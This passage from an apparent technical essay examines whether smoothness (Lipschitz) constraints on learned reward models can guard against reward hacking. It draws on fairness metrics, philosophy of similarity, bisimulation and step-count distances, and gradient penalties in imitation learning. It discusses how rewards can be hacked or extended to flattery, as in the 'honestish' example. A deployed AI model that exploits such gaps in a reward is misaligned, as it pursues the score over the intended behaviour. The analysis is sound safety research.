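The strong reading of the relocation claim, that choosing a metric fixes the reward, is false because a metric that permits a reward r always permits −r too. This is also why smoothness is such a weak test. Dwork and colleagues made the same point about decisions on people in 2012, when they wrote that a metric "need not determine (or even suggest)" a particular classification scheme. In their example, a metric captures which people have similar creditworthiness, and two advertisers can both respect it even though one wants to reach people with low credit and the other people with good credit.

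In their framework, the advertiser's aims enter separately, through a loss function that assigns a loss to each outcome for each person. A computer then finds the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the constraint. For a learned reward, human comparisons serve as the loss function by supplying the preferences, and the metric limits how sharply those preferences may vary from one state to another.

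Whoever defines a metric can veto distinctions between cases. If the metric puts two people at distance zero, an advertiser may not treat them differently, however profitable it would be. Dwork and colleagues want an outside body to hold this veto because they distrust the company. With learned rewards, the developer usually holds the veto, and it applies to the annotators. If the developer's metric puts two answers at distance zero, no number of human judgements can teach the reward model to distinguish them.

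The strong reading does hold in a few special cases. The trivial metric allows only constant rewards, and a reasonable metric can have the same effect if the output is yes or no. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the possible cases form a connected continuum, only constant yes-or-no rules satisfy the constraint, because any other rule has to jump somewhere between neighbouring cases.

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) finds it at least as compelling that dissimilar people should be treated dissimilarly as that similar people should be treated similarly. Eva formulates an inverse Lipschitz condition, under which the difference in treatment must be at least the distance between the people. If a reward had to meet both conditions with L = 1, the gap between any two rewards would equal the distance between the states. Suppose state b is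 at distance 1 from state a, and set r(a) = 0, since only gaps matter. Then r(b) is either 1 or −1, and a state at distance 3 from a and 2 from b must have a reward of 3 in the first case and −3 in the second. Every other reward follows in the same way, so the metric would determine the whole reward except whether it rises or falls from a to b. The ordinary Lipschitz constraint leaves much more open because it only caps the gaps.

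### From fair decisions back to a metric

It is also always possible to derive a metric from values. In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) imagine an expert who can't explain what makes a lending rule fair but recognises a fair one on seeing it. They show that asking the expert about every possible rule, together with the possible contexts for judging it, would recover all the rules the expert considers fair. Each of these rules yields a coarse metric, in which people who receive the same decision are at distance 0 and people who receive different decisions are at distance 1. The proof establishes that such metrics exist, but the procedure is impractical because even 30 applicants allow more than a billion yes-or-no rules. Dwork and colleagues suggest building finer distances by combining the answers of several experts who differ in how much unfairness they tolerate.

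Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues also consider a less decisive expert, who has a sense of which people belong together but may not know what decision they should get. This expert can't tell a rule from its exact opposite, so the questioner can learn how the applicants divide into two groups but not which group should get the loan. This is the same ambiguity as between r and −r, but here it arises in the judgments of the person who supplies the metric. They take their results as evidence for the conjecture that "a metric is always at the heart of fairness".

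If they are right, even a cleverer definition would need a metric. But their construction also shows that a metric requires no more knowledge than the decisions do. Anyone who could write down the correct reward could immediately calculate the metric it implies. The moderate reading is true only if the reverse also holds, meaning that someone with a useful metric would already have done most of the work of specifying the reward.

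The argument that choosing a metric amounts to choosing values has some support. Tramèr and colleagues proved that an aligned distance between images is as hard to construct as the classifier it would replace. Ben-David and colleagues remark that learning would not be so hard if the learner already knew the metric for the task. But both are describing a metric that gets the important distances right. A safeguard can use a much rougher one, as long as L times the distance between two answers is never smaller than the true difference in their rewards. An engineer who can't say whether tact should outweigh frankness can leave tactful and frank answers far apart.

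### How much there is to specify

Specifying a metric pair by pair takes far more numbers than specifying a reward. A reward on n states takes n numbers, or n − 1 once someone fixes the zero point, while a metric takes n(n − 1)/2 distances. For a thousand answers, that means 1,000 rewards or 499,500 distances. By this count, a developer would do better to score every answer directly than to specify how similar the answers are.

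An earlier version of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz 2022) calls the equivalent for decisions about people "Leibniz fairness". An ideal decision-maker decides each individual's prediction separately, considering everything relevant, which leaves no room for manipulation. But these predictions have no implications for anyone new. A list of distances would have the same defect. A metric is useful only if it covers states that nobody has considered individually, so it has to be a formula.

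A short formula can define a metric. Suppose the distance between two states is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible states, a reward for each, and about 550 billion distances between them, but only 20 weights. With L = 1, each weight is the most that changing its feature alone can change the reward.

This comparison overstates the metric's advantage, because a reward can be a short formula too. A reward that gives points for each feature and adds them up also takes 20 numbers, so the saving comes from using a simple formula, not from specifying a metric. Setting a metric's weights does require fewer decisions about what is good, however. The weights are upper limits with no sign, so an engineer can allow tone to change the reward by up to 2 without deciding whether a warm tone is better than a formal one. They also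 permit rewards that no simple sum could express, such as one in which a warm tone is good in condolences and bad in contracts.

Weights of zero give the largest reduction in the number of rewards left to learn. Ignoring ten irrelevant yes-or-no features, for example, cuts that number from 1,048,576 to 1,024. Saying "layout never matters" is still a value judgement, but it takes only one sentence.

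*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) calls the need for a metric the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice. It proposes a compromise between a full list of distances and a fixed formula. A human judge gives distances only from a few representative people, and an algorithm uses them to approximate the rest and to generalise to people the judge has never seen. With a thousand people and five representatives, the judge gives at most 4,985 distances instead of 499,500. So few can help because the triangle inequality limits what the other distances can be. If person s is 0.9 from a representative and person t is 0.2 from the same representative, s and t must be at least 0.7 apart.

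With a single representative, this lower bound is the difference between two people's distances from that representative. It has the same form as an implied metric, with the distance from the representative in place of the reward. The judge has then given one number per person, the same number of values a reward requires. A metric built this way would be a reward under another name, although it would measure resemblance to one person rather than merit.

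The moderate reading is correct about an exact metric but wrong about a rough one, which may consist of a few weights and some features confidently given zero weight. How much a rough metric helps in practice also depends on whether people can judge similarity more reliably than value.

### Fleisher's objections

Most of these arguments are about how many numbers are involved, not where the numbers come from. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that the sources are also a problem. Fleisher rejects the idea that treating similar people similarly defines fairness. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies that definition, and so does a court system that raises everyone's risk score by the same arbitrary amount. Defendants have good reason to complain about such an increase, whereas adding a constant to every reward changes no preference.

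Fleisher's objection about prior moral judgement comes closest to the relocation claim. In one example, an admissions system learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its choices predict success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. In another, a system learns from a university that practises affirmative action to add points to Black applicants' test scores. Both systems take race into account, and for each, someone can construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Only a moral judgement about when race may count distinguishes the two, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't supply one. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, and call it the problem of emptiness.

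A reward model for a chatbot could raise the same difficulty. The reward may favour worse answers for people who write in dialect if the metric puts a question in dialect far from the same question in standard English, but not if it puts the two close together. In either case, the reward can satisfy the constraint set by its own metric.

The best reply, which Fleisher considers promising, is that a metric is a useful way to collect moral judgements once people have made them. People can judge a few cases and use the metric to apply those judgements to many others. This reply gives up the claim to define fairness, but a smoothness safeguard doesn't need to define good behaviour. It only has to catch some errors in a reward that gets its content from elsewhere. Fleisher also discusses a defence of individual fairness based on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular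 judgements until they fit together. Fleisher answers that a good fit might justify accepting individual fairness as a principle but would not make it an informative definition.

The next objection is that the people who judge similarity may share a bias. Averaging over many judges reduces random error, so the average of a hundred independent judgements has about a tenth of the error of one. It doesn't remove a shared bias, and Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on biases that people don't know they have. Fleisher's remedy is to combine individual fairness with statistical checks on groups, which can reveal a bias that is visible only in the aggregate. Learned rewards face an extra difficulty if the same annotators supply both the preferences and the similarity judgements, because a prejudice they share will shape both the reward and the metric, and the metric will not reveal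 it.

Developers might avoid human judges by letting a second model determine which features make people similar. Eva objects that somebody must then ensure that the second model is fair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, and so on without end. Using a different test raises the question of why the Lipschitz condition, if it is a test of fairness, doesn't apply to the second model too, and using no test means trusting the second model blindly. Eva adds that equally accurate models can imply very different metrics, which leaves no principled way to choose among them. Letting people choose their own metric doesn't help much, since someone with an optimistic view of their society might pick one that ignores racial bias. Eva concludes that fairness tests should compare groups, whose similarity can be calculated from how common the predicted trait is in each.

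The regress is a less serious problem for a safeguard than for a definition of fairness. A second model can expose a reward model's errors even if it makes mistakes of its own, as long as those mistakes are different. A metric taken from the reward model's own layers does not meet this condition.

Fleisher's last objection is that for some decisions no correct metric exists. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have equal grades and test scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee prefers the new Claire to the old one but still can't choose between her and Bridget, which seems reasonable. Now suppose Alice is the ideal applicant, and applicants are better the closer they are to her. Since the committee can't decide, Fleisher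 reasons, Bridget must be exactly as far from Alice as both the old Claire and the new one. But the new Claire must also be closer to Alice than the old one, and no three distances can meet all these conditions.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which would leave some pairs of applicants unranked. This would avoid the contradiction, but a ranking doesn't record how much applicants differ, so it constrains treatment less.

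The proof depends on treating indecision as equal distance from the ideal, which a similarity metric need not do. A metric can put the two versions of Claire 0.02 apart and Bridget 0.5 from both, which marks Bridget as a different kind of applicant without ranking her. The contradiction is harder to avoid for the reward itself, because the reward model has to score Bridget on the same scale as both versions of Claire. If annotators split evenly between Bridget and each version of Claire but prefer the new Claire to the old, no assignment of rewards fits all three results under the Bradley–Terry model.

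## Whether similarity can be fixed without a value judgement

The fourth premise of the relocation claim is that nobody can choose a metric without judging which differences between states matter. The other premises are mathematical, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to find a metric that doesn't come from values. Lawyers and philosophers were debating whether similarity has a source other than values long before reward models existed. Computer scientists have since built metrics from an environment's behaviour, which looks more promising because that behaviour is a matter of fact.

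### Whether "treat like cases alike" is empty

Peter Westen, an American law professor, made the legal version of the argument in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that in the maxim that we should treat like people alike, "like" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. To know which respects matter morally, we need a rule about who should get what. Westen argued that once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person directly, and comparing people adds nothing.

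The two readings that Westen rejects correspond exactly to the discrete metric, under which no two different states are alike, and the trivial metric, under which all states are alike.

Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky thought the principle was still necessary because no other concept gives us a reason to care whether people are treated differently. A smoothness constraint similarly requires a justification when two states receive very different scores, although the metric determines what counts as a justification.

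Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), applied Westen's argument to rules. The United States constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but the text doesn't settle whether that covers hanging the Governor in effigy, or hanging the Governor. Both acts express a political opinion, and neither uses words. A second rule for interpreting the first would need interpreting too. Burton thinks judges decide by comparison, because hanging an effigy is like giving a speech against the Governor, and hanging the Governor is like killing one's spouse. If equality is empty because it depends on outside values, then rules are empty too, so Burton concludes that something is wrong with Westen's test for emptiness.

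Developers of reward models are in much the same position as Burton's judges. They have verdicts on some cases and need a standard of similarity to extend them to others. If they had a complete rule for what makes an answer good, they could use it as the reward and would need neither annotators nor smoothness. But Burton's reply doesn't make the standard of similarity neutral, since Burton also holds that judges make a normative judgement when they decide which similarities are important.

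Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional maxim is a tautology, but identifies another principle that isn't: the way we treat one person is itself a reason to treat another the same way. The counterpart for learned rewards is that one answer's score is evidence about its neighbour's score. This is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the metric, so the question of where the metric comes from remains.

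### Luggage, emeralds and ducklings

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity means nothing until someone names the respects in which things are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander notices the shape, size and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about destination and ownership. They would disagree about which two bags are most alike, and none would be mistaken.

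The example also suggests that facts can help fix the metric. Once we know that the pilot wants to fly safely, physics determines that weight is relevant and colour isn't. The value judgement is in the purpose, and the metric follows from the purpose and the facts.

Goodman's older puzzle about "grue" shows why observations can't supply the respects in which things count as similar. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before 2050.

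We can construct a similar property for rewards. An answer is "honestish" if annotators have judged it and it is honest, or if they haven't judged it and it is flattering. If the annotators gave high scores to all the honest answers they saw, they also gave high scores to all the honestish answers they saw. A metric that puts honestish answers close together will therefore extend the high scores to flattery that nobody has judged. No engineer would write down such a metric, but the labels alone contain no evidence against it.

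Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if we try to be neutral by counting every property equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. This result is known as the ugly duckling theorem. For example, suppose there are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. If we identify a property with the set of birds that have it, there are eight possible properties.

| Birds that have the property | A and B | A and C | B and C |
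|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| A | differ | differ | agree |
| B | differ | agree | differ |
| C | agree | differ | differ |
| A and B | agree | differ | differ |
| A and C | differ | agree | differ |
| B and C | differ | differ | agree |
| All three | agree | agree | agree |

Each pair agrees on four properties and differs on four, so the duckling resembles each swan exactly as much as the swans resemble each other. Somebody could choose to count being white, which swans A and B share, more than an artificial property such as being either B or the duckling, C. If whiteness gets a weight of 10 and every other property a weight of 1, the swans stay at distance 4 from each other and the duckling moves to distance 13 from both, but this result depends on the weights that person chose.

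With equal weights, every pair of birds is at distance 4, and dividing by 4 gives the discrete metric. The same holds for any number of states, because any two of them differ on exactly half of all possible properties. So a perfectly neutral metric exists, but it is useless as a safeguard.

### Whether natural properties help

Several philosophers have answered that some properties count more towards similarity than others. W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that evolution gave people an innate sense of similarity, since animals that generalised badly tended to die before reproducing. David Lewis held that some properties, such as mass and charge, are natural regardless of anyone's interests, and that things are genuinely similar when they share natural properties.

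Peter Gärdenfors represents things as points in spaces, such as the space of colours, and calls a property natural if its region is convex, meaning that whatever lies between two members is also a member. Anything between two shades of red is red. Grue fails this test if we plot colour against the date of first examination. A turquoise emerald first examined in 2046 isn't grue, although it lies halfway between two emeralds that are, a green one first examined in 2040 and a blue one first examined in 2052.

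These accounts give us reasons to reject grue and Watanabe's artificial properties without asking what is good. However, they mostly explain why some properties are better for prediction, and a property can be good for prediction without mattering morally. Sometimes the same property serves both purposes, as when 5 mg and 50 mg of a medicine differ in mass and that is the difference that matters to the patient. But two operations can match in every physical detail inside the operating theatre even though only one patient consented. Conversely, skin colour is easy to perceive and forms a tidy region in colour space, but a lending rule should ignore it.

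Gärdenfors's method also needs distances to begin with, because it divides a space by assigning each point to the nearest prototype, such as a typical red. For colours, these distances can come from human perception, without anyone deciding which colours are good. It is harder to see what could supply them when a metric has to combine different kinds of difference. For example, no fact about nature determines how many milligrams of a drug are equivalent to one degree of fever, unless we also ask what each does to the patient.

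### A metric made from consequences

One way to compare such differences is to look at what they lead to. Two states could count as similar if they have similar futures, however different they look. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first published in 2004) turned this idea into the bisimulation metric.

Their setting is an environment in which a system repeatedly chooses an action. Each action brings an immediate reward and leads to various next states with certain probabilities. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead to each group of bisimilar states. This is an all-or-nothing relation, so the smallest change in a probability can destroy it. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced it with a distance:

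d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the set of probabilities for the next state. The constants c_R and c_T weight the present and the future, and add up to at most 1. W is the Kantorovich distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. If the probabilities are piles of earth, one on each state, W is the least work needed to rearrange one set of piles into the other, where moving a unit of earth from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work.

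Since W depends on d, the distance appears on both sides of the equation. The equation can be solved by setting every distance to zero, calculating the right-hand side, using the results as the new distances, and repeating. After n rounds, the remaining error is at most c_T to the power n, so with c_T = 0.9, every distance is within 0.01 of its correct value after 44 rounds. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a version with c_R = 1 and shows that the equation has only one solution.

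For example, suppose a robot ends up either at a charger, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, or in a ditch, where it earns nothing forever. It rolls to the charger with probability 0.5 from spot A and 0.6 from spot B, and otherwise falls into the ditch. The spots themselves earn nothing, and there is only one action. Let c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9. The distance between the charger and the ditch satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1. A and B have the same reward, and turning A's probabilities into B's means moving 0.1 from the ditch to the charger, so W = 0.1 and d(A, B) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Under this metric A and B are nearly equivalent, while strict bisimulation only classifies them as different.

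### Why values are smooth under this metric

The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9, the charger is worth 10, spot A is worth 4.5 and spot B is worth 5.4. Ferns and colleagues prove that

c_R · |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

for every pair of states, provided γ is no greater than c_T. For A and B, the left side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, exactly the distance between them.

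The proof adds one future step at a time. With no steps left, every value is zero and the inequality holds. Suppose it holds with n steps left, and consider one more. The immediate rewards contribute at most the first term in the definition of d. To bound the contribution of later rewards, we match the possible next states of s with those of t, using the earth mover's plan that minimizes the average distance between matched states. By assumption, the values of two matched states differ by no more than their distance allows, so later rewards contribute at most the second term. The best policy may choose different actions in the two states, but the gap between two maximums is never larger than the biggest gap for a single action.

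Values are provably smooth under this metric, whereas with most metrics developers have to assume that similar states have similar values. The guarantee can still be loose. With the same constants, if engineers merge all states within 0.01 of a chosen state and use the averages, the proven bound on the error in value is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### The reward inside the metric

The theorem holds because the metric's first term is the reward gap. If the charger earned nothing, all four states in the example would be at distance zero from each other, and the metric would not distinguish a charged robot from a robot in a ditch.

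*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical problem. It cites a proof that no bisimulation distance under a fixed policy can exceed c_R / (1 − c_T) times the largest gap in immediate reward. With the constants used for the robot, the factor is 1. A system that gets a reward only for completing a task may spend most of its early training without any, so all the distances shrink towards zero. Liang and colleagues keep the distances positive by replacing the actual reward with a prediction that includes random noise. However, their proof for regions without reward relies entirely on the noise, which is unrelated to what matters in those regions.

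Anyone using a bisimulation metric as a safeguard must choose which reward to put into it. Developers don't have the true reward. If they use the learned reward, it passes the test automatically, as it does with the implied metric. The second term in the definition is never negative, so c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| can never exceed d(s, t). Every learned reward therefore satisfies the Lipschitz constraint with L = 1/c_R, whatever its errors. If a reward model mistakenly gave the robot a reward of 5 for lying in the ditch, the metric would increase the distance between the ditch and the charger enough to satisfy the constraint.

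A more useful option is to use a rough reward that people trust, such as a penalty for injuring someone and zero for everything else. The recursion then extends this one judgement to every state from which an injury is likely, using only facts about the environment. An unlocked medicine cabinet would be far from a locked one if children were around, but close to it otherwise. The metric still contains a value judgement, but a much smaller one than a complete reward. It also ignores everything the rough reward leaves out, so it might put a polite robot and a rude one at distance zero.

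Researchers also disagree about how to measure the reward gap. A popular version of the metric compares the average reward a fixed policy earns in each state. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns −1 in state s, while every action in state t earns 0. Both averages are 0, so the reward gap is 0. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for averaging the gap over all pairs of actions instead, which gives 1. Both calculations are reasonable, but whether a gamble resembles a guaranteed outcome with the same average depends partly on how much someone dislikes risk.

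Another option is to replace the reward with a different comparison. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. A classifier compares two actions and assigns a distance of 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict, and 0.5 otherwise. The sum of these distances over future steps, with later steps discounted, measures how far two runs from the same starting point diverge. Training on this measure reduced variation between runs in seven of eight model-benchmark combinations, by up to 50.5 percent, and task progress improved in all eight.

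This measure needs no human labels, and nobody has to define success. But the classifier assigns a distance of 1 to any two actions that contradict each other, whether they disagree about a font or a dose. Abichandani and colleagues point out that consistency is independent of correctness, since an agent can fail the same way every time. Their results show that the recursion can work without a reward, as long as something else determines which differences count.

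### How well different metrics carry values over

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) compares a range of metrics by which quantities are guaranteed to vary smoothly under each. The main metrics are below.

| Metric | When two states are close | Uses the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Only if they are identical | No |
| Trivial | Always | No |
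| Bisimulation | Each action has similar results in both | Yes |
| Lax bisimulation | Each action in one has a counterpart with similar results in the other | Yes |
| Optimal-value | Each action is worth about the same in both under the best policy | Yes |
| All-policy | Each action is worth about the same in both under every policy | Yes |

The only two that don't use the reward are the two extremes, which are useless as safeguards.

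Le Lan and colleagues then tested six metrics on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 200 states and five actions. They revealed the optimal values of some states and estimated each of the others by copying the value of its nearest revealed neighbour. Lax bisimulation gave the best estimates. When they estimated the value of each action separately, the optimal-value metric did particularly well, but lax bisimulation failed because it can match turning left in one state with turning right in another.

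The original bisimulation metric performed poorly overall. Le Lan and colleagues call it too conservative because it separates two states whenever some sequence of actions has different results in them, even if no sensible policy would choose that sequence.

The researchers calculated the optimal-value metric from the optimal values themselves, so it unsurprisingly predicted those values well. A developer who could calculate this metric for a real task would already know what the best policy can achieve from every state. However, random environments lack the walls, objects and distances that a metric could use in real environments, which makes them a hard test for metrics that don't use the reward.

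### Counting steps

The simplest way to use that structure is to count the steps from one state to another. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of two points on opposite sides of a maze wall, which are close together on a map but may be many steps apart. Counting steps captures this separation and doesn't require knowing where the reward is.

Such distances are also practical to learn. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate them from recordings of behaviour without reward labels. Their method found routes of up to 4,000 steps in simulation and worked on a real robot arm. The distance is a quasimetric, which satisfies the triangle inequality but can differ by direction, as when it's quicker to walk down a hill than up it.

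Gottesman and colleagues prove that the number of steps between two states limits how much their values can differ. Suppose a system can always get from either of two states to the other in one step, rewards are never negative, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then the best achievable totals of discounted reward from the two states differ by at most 10 percent of the larger one. This is because the system can move from the worse state to the better one and continue from there, losing only one step of discounting.

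This reasoning requires a path from the worse state to the better one. Suppose an assistant has drafted an email that would send a patient's medical records to the wrong person. One click sends the email, but no action can undo the disclosure, so the distance between the unsent and sent states is 1 in one direction and infinite in the other. Sending is much worse than not sending, and the theorem doesn't apply because there is no path back.

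If the email were a call for help that ought to go out, the unsent state would be the worse one, but it would still have at least 90 percent of the sent state's value because it is only one click away. A single step can therefore reduce value by any amount but can increase it only slightly.

A Lipschitz constraint needs one distance for both directions, so developers have to combine the two numbers. If they use the smaller one, the sent and unsent emails are at distance 1, and with L = 0.1 the reward model can predict at most a 52.5 percent preference for not sending. The smaller number also isn't a proper metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose typing either of two unrelated emails takes 300 keystrokes and deleting everything takes one command. Each email is at distance 1 from the blank page, so the triangle inequality would put them at most 2 apart, but turning one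 into the other takes 301 steps.

The round-trip distance, which adds the distances in the two directions, does satisfy the triangle inequality. It puts the sent and unsent emails infinitely far apart, so the constraint allows any difference in reward between them. It also separates an intact vase from a cracked one, even if the two camera images are almost identical, because a robot that can crack a vase usually can't mend it. This improves on a metric on pixels, since it captures a threshold people care about without anyone having to specify that vases matter.

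Step distances also separate many states that have the same value. A cleaning robot might work in two identical kitchens on opposite sides of a city. They are thousands of steps apart, so the reward model would learn almost nothing about one from judgements about the other. The only harm is that it would need extra labels. A bisimulation metric would put the kitchens at distance zero if the same things happened in both.

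A more serious difficulty is that almost every change is irreversible if we describe it in enough detail. If the state includes a clock, no state ever occurs twice, so every round trip is infinite and the constraint permits any reward. To prevent this, someone has to decide that a change in the clock doesn't count and a crack in the vase does. That decision is a value judgement, although it may require only a short list of things to ignore.

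Step distances work even less well for text. A conversation only gets longer, so if each new word is a step, no transcript can lead back to an earlier one. If edits are allowed, the distance is the number of edits, and "take 5 mg" is again one character away from "take 50 mg". A chatbot's reward model also usually scores a finished answer, whereas the theorem about nearby values concerns what a system can still achieve afterwards.

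Finally, the number of steps between two states depends on the policy. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) defines distance as the expected number of steps and distinguishes the steps the best policy would need from those the current policy takes. Suppose a patient's oxygen supply has a switch. For the best policy, on and off are one step apart in both directions, so the two states have similar values, assuming the policy switches the supply back on immediately. A policy that never checks the switch may never get back from off to on, which makes its round-trip distance infinite.

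## The metric in rewards learned for robots and simulated control

The first researchers to enforce a Lipschitz limit on learned rewards measured distance as the straight-line distance between lists of sensor readings, rather than by consequences or by counting steps. The main experiments, on simulated robots, date from 2020 to 2024. They were meant to make training work, not to prevent reward hacking, but they show what happens when a metric comes from the input format.

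### Learning a reward by telling expert from imitator

Adversarial imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, such as a robot that already walks well. A new policy acts in the simulator, at first roughly at random. A second network, the discriminator, takes a situation and an action and outputs the probability D that they came from the expert. Training pushes D towards 1 on the recordings and towards 0 on the policy's behaviour.

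The policy then trains on a reward calculated from D, typically −log(1 − D). This reward is 0.01 when D is 0.01, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 4.6 when D is 0.99, so the policy gets more reward when it fools the discriminator. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

However, there are few recordings. Blondé and colleagues used ten per robot and kept one step in twenty, which left about 500 examples. A discriminator can memorise these examples and give them high scores while scoring the states in between near zero. The resulting narrow peaks in the reward do the most harm in off-policy methods, which reuse old experience and train a third network, the critic, to predict future reward partly from its own earlier predictions. The peaks carry over into the critic's predictions, and the policy overfits to them.

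The gradient penalty flattens these peaks by adding a term to the discriminator's training loss:

λ · (‖∇D‖ − 1)²

∇D is the vector of D's slopes along each input coordinate, and the double bars give the vector's length. With λ = 10, a length of 3 adds a penalty of 40 and a length of 1 adds none. The formula also penalises lengths below 1, but a version that penalised only lengths above 1 worked about as well.

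### What smoothness bought

Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on six simulated robots, from a double pendulum with 11 sensor readings to a humanoid with 376. Without it, the policies collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Adding some randomness to the expert examples' labels helped much more, but the policies still fell far short of the expert. With the penalty, they came close to expert performance, and the improvement was large on every robot except the pendulum.

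The penalty mattered much less in an older, on-policy version of the method, which learns from fresh experience and doesn't use that kind of critic. Policies trained without the penalty still reached peak performance, and on two of the five robots they reached it sooner than with the penalty. Smoothness seems mainly to have fixed a problem the critic created, which is a narrower benefit than stopping a policy from getting high scores for bad behaviour.

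Too much smoothing was also harmful. When Blondé and colleagues pushed the slope towards 0 instead of 1, the policies learned poorly unless the penalty was very weak.

### Sensor units as a metric

Blondé and colleagues measured distance in the units of the discriminator's inputs, so changing the units can make the limit useless. Suppose one input is the height of a robot's torso in metres. A maximum slope of 1 then allows D to change by at most 0.01 when the torso drops by a centimetre. If the sensor reports millimetres instead, the same drop is a distance of 10, and the limit no longer restricts how much D can change, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

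Engineers often rescale inputs so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Blondé and colleagues did this for the policy and the critic, but not for the discriminator, because rescaling mostly hurt performance there. Whoever designed the simulated robots' lists of sensor readings therefore set the metric on states. Those designers had to decide what a controller needs to know, not which situations deserve similar rewards.

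Straight-line distance can also misrepresent how close two readings from a single sensor are. If a compass reports headings from −180 to 180 degrees, the headings 179 and −179 are two degrees apart, but their numerical difference is 358. A smoothness constraint based on the raw numbers would let these nearly identical headings get very different rewards. An engineer can fix this by supplying the sine and cosine of the angle instead, which changes the metric.

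### From smooth rewards to smooth values

A policy learns from the total reward it can expect, so a smooth reward helps most if these totals are smooth too. Suppose the reward has a slope of at most δ, and one step of the policy and the environment makes the distance between two states at most K times as large. After n steps, the rewards can differ by up to δKⁿ times the original distance. With a discount factor γ, adding up all the steps gives a maximum slope for the total of

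δ · (1 + γK + γ²K² + …) = δ / (1 − γK),

provided that γK is less than 1. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum slope is 10 if K = 1 and 100 if K = 1.1. If K = 1.2, the sum grows without limit, and a smooth reward guarantees nothing about the long-run totals. A robot that is starting to fall may be in this position, because a small difference in how far it leans grows with every step.

Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations", but their bound on it is too small. Their formula is δ / √(1 − γ²C), where C measures how much one step can amplify a squared difference. If the state never changes and the reward is δ times the state, then C = 1, and with γ = 0.9 the formula gives a maximum slope of about 2.3δ. The true slope is 10δ, because every step adds the same difference again. The proof omits the cross terms when it bounds the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. Their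 qualitative point about compounding is still correct.

K also depends on the metric. Suppose a cart coasts along a track, each step lasts one second, and the state lists the cart's position in metres and its velocity in metres per second. Two carts with different velocities drift apart, and K is about 1.62, so with γ = 0.9 there is no finite bound. If velocity is in decimetres per second instead, K falls to about 1.05 and the bound is about 19δ. The cart behaves the same, but the limit on the reward is looser because it now permits a slope ten times as steep in velocity.

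### Where the limit applies

Blondé and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the points at which to apply the penalty: along straight lines between expert examples and examples from the policy, in a cloud of random noise around the expert examples, and in a similar cloud around the policy's own. The lines gave the best results on every robot except the pendulum. With the clouds, performance became unstable late in training on two robots. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the lines work better because they get shorter as the policy approaches the expert, which concentrates the penalty on the states the policy still has to cross. The clouds stay the same size throughout training.

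They also measured how well the limit held at the states the policies visited, using an index that equals 1 when the slope is within the limit and falls towards 0 as the slope rises above it. The index was close to 1 with the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the clouds, and near 0 without any penalty. Policies with a higher index also earned more reward. These results show that a local penalty can make the limit hold at the states a policy visits, which is where a safeguard needs it. They don't prove that smoothness caused the success, since a policy that imitates well also stays close to the expert examples, where the penalty was applied.

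The penalty limits the slope of D, but the policy trains on −log(1 − D), whose slope is the slope of D divided by 1 − D. If D has a slope of at most 1, the reward's slope can reach 2 where D = 0.5 and 100 where D = 0.99. Blondé and colleagues compare this to training wheels, because the limit is strict early on, when scores are low, and loosens as the policy improves. They expect D to stay well below 1 on the policy's behaviour. This is the wrong way round for a safeguard against reward hacking, because the limit is weakest where the reward is highest.

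### Half a million agents

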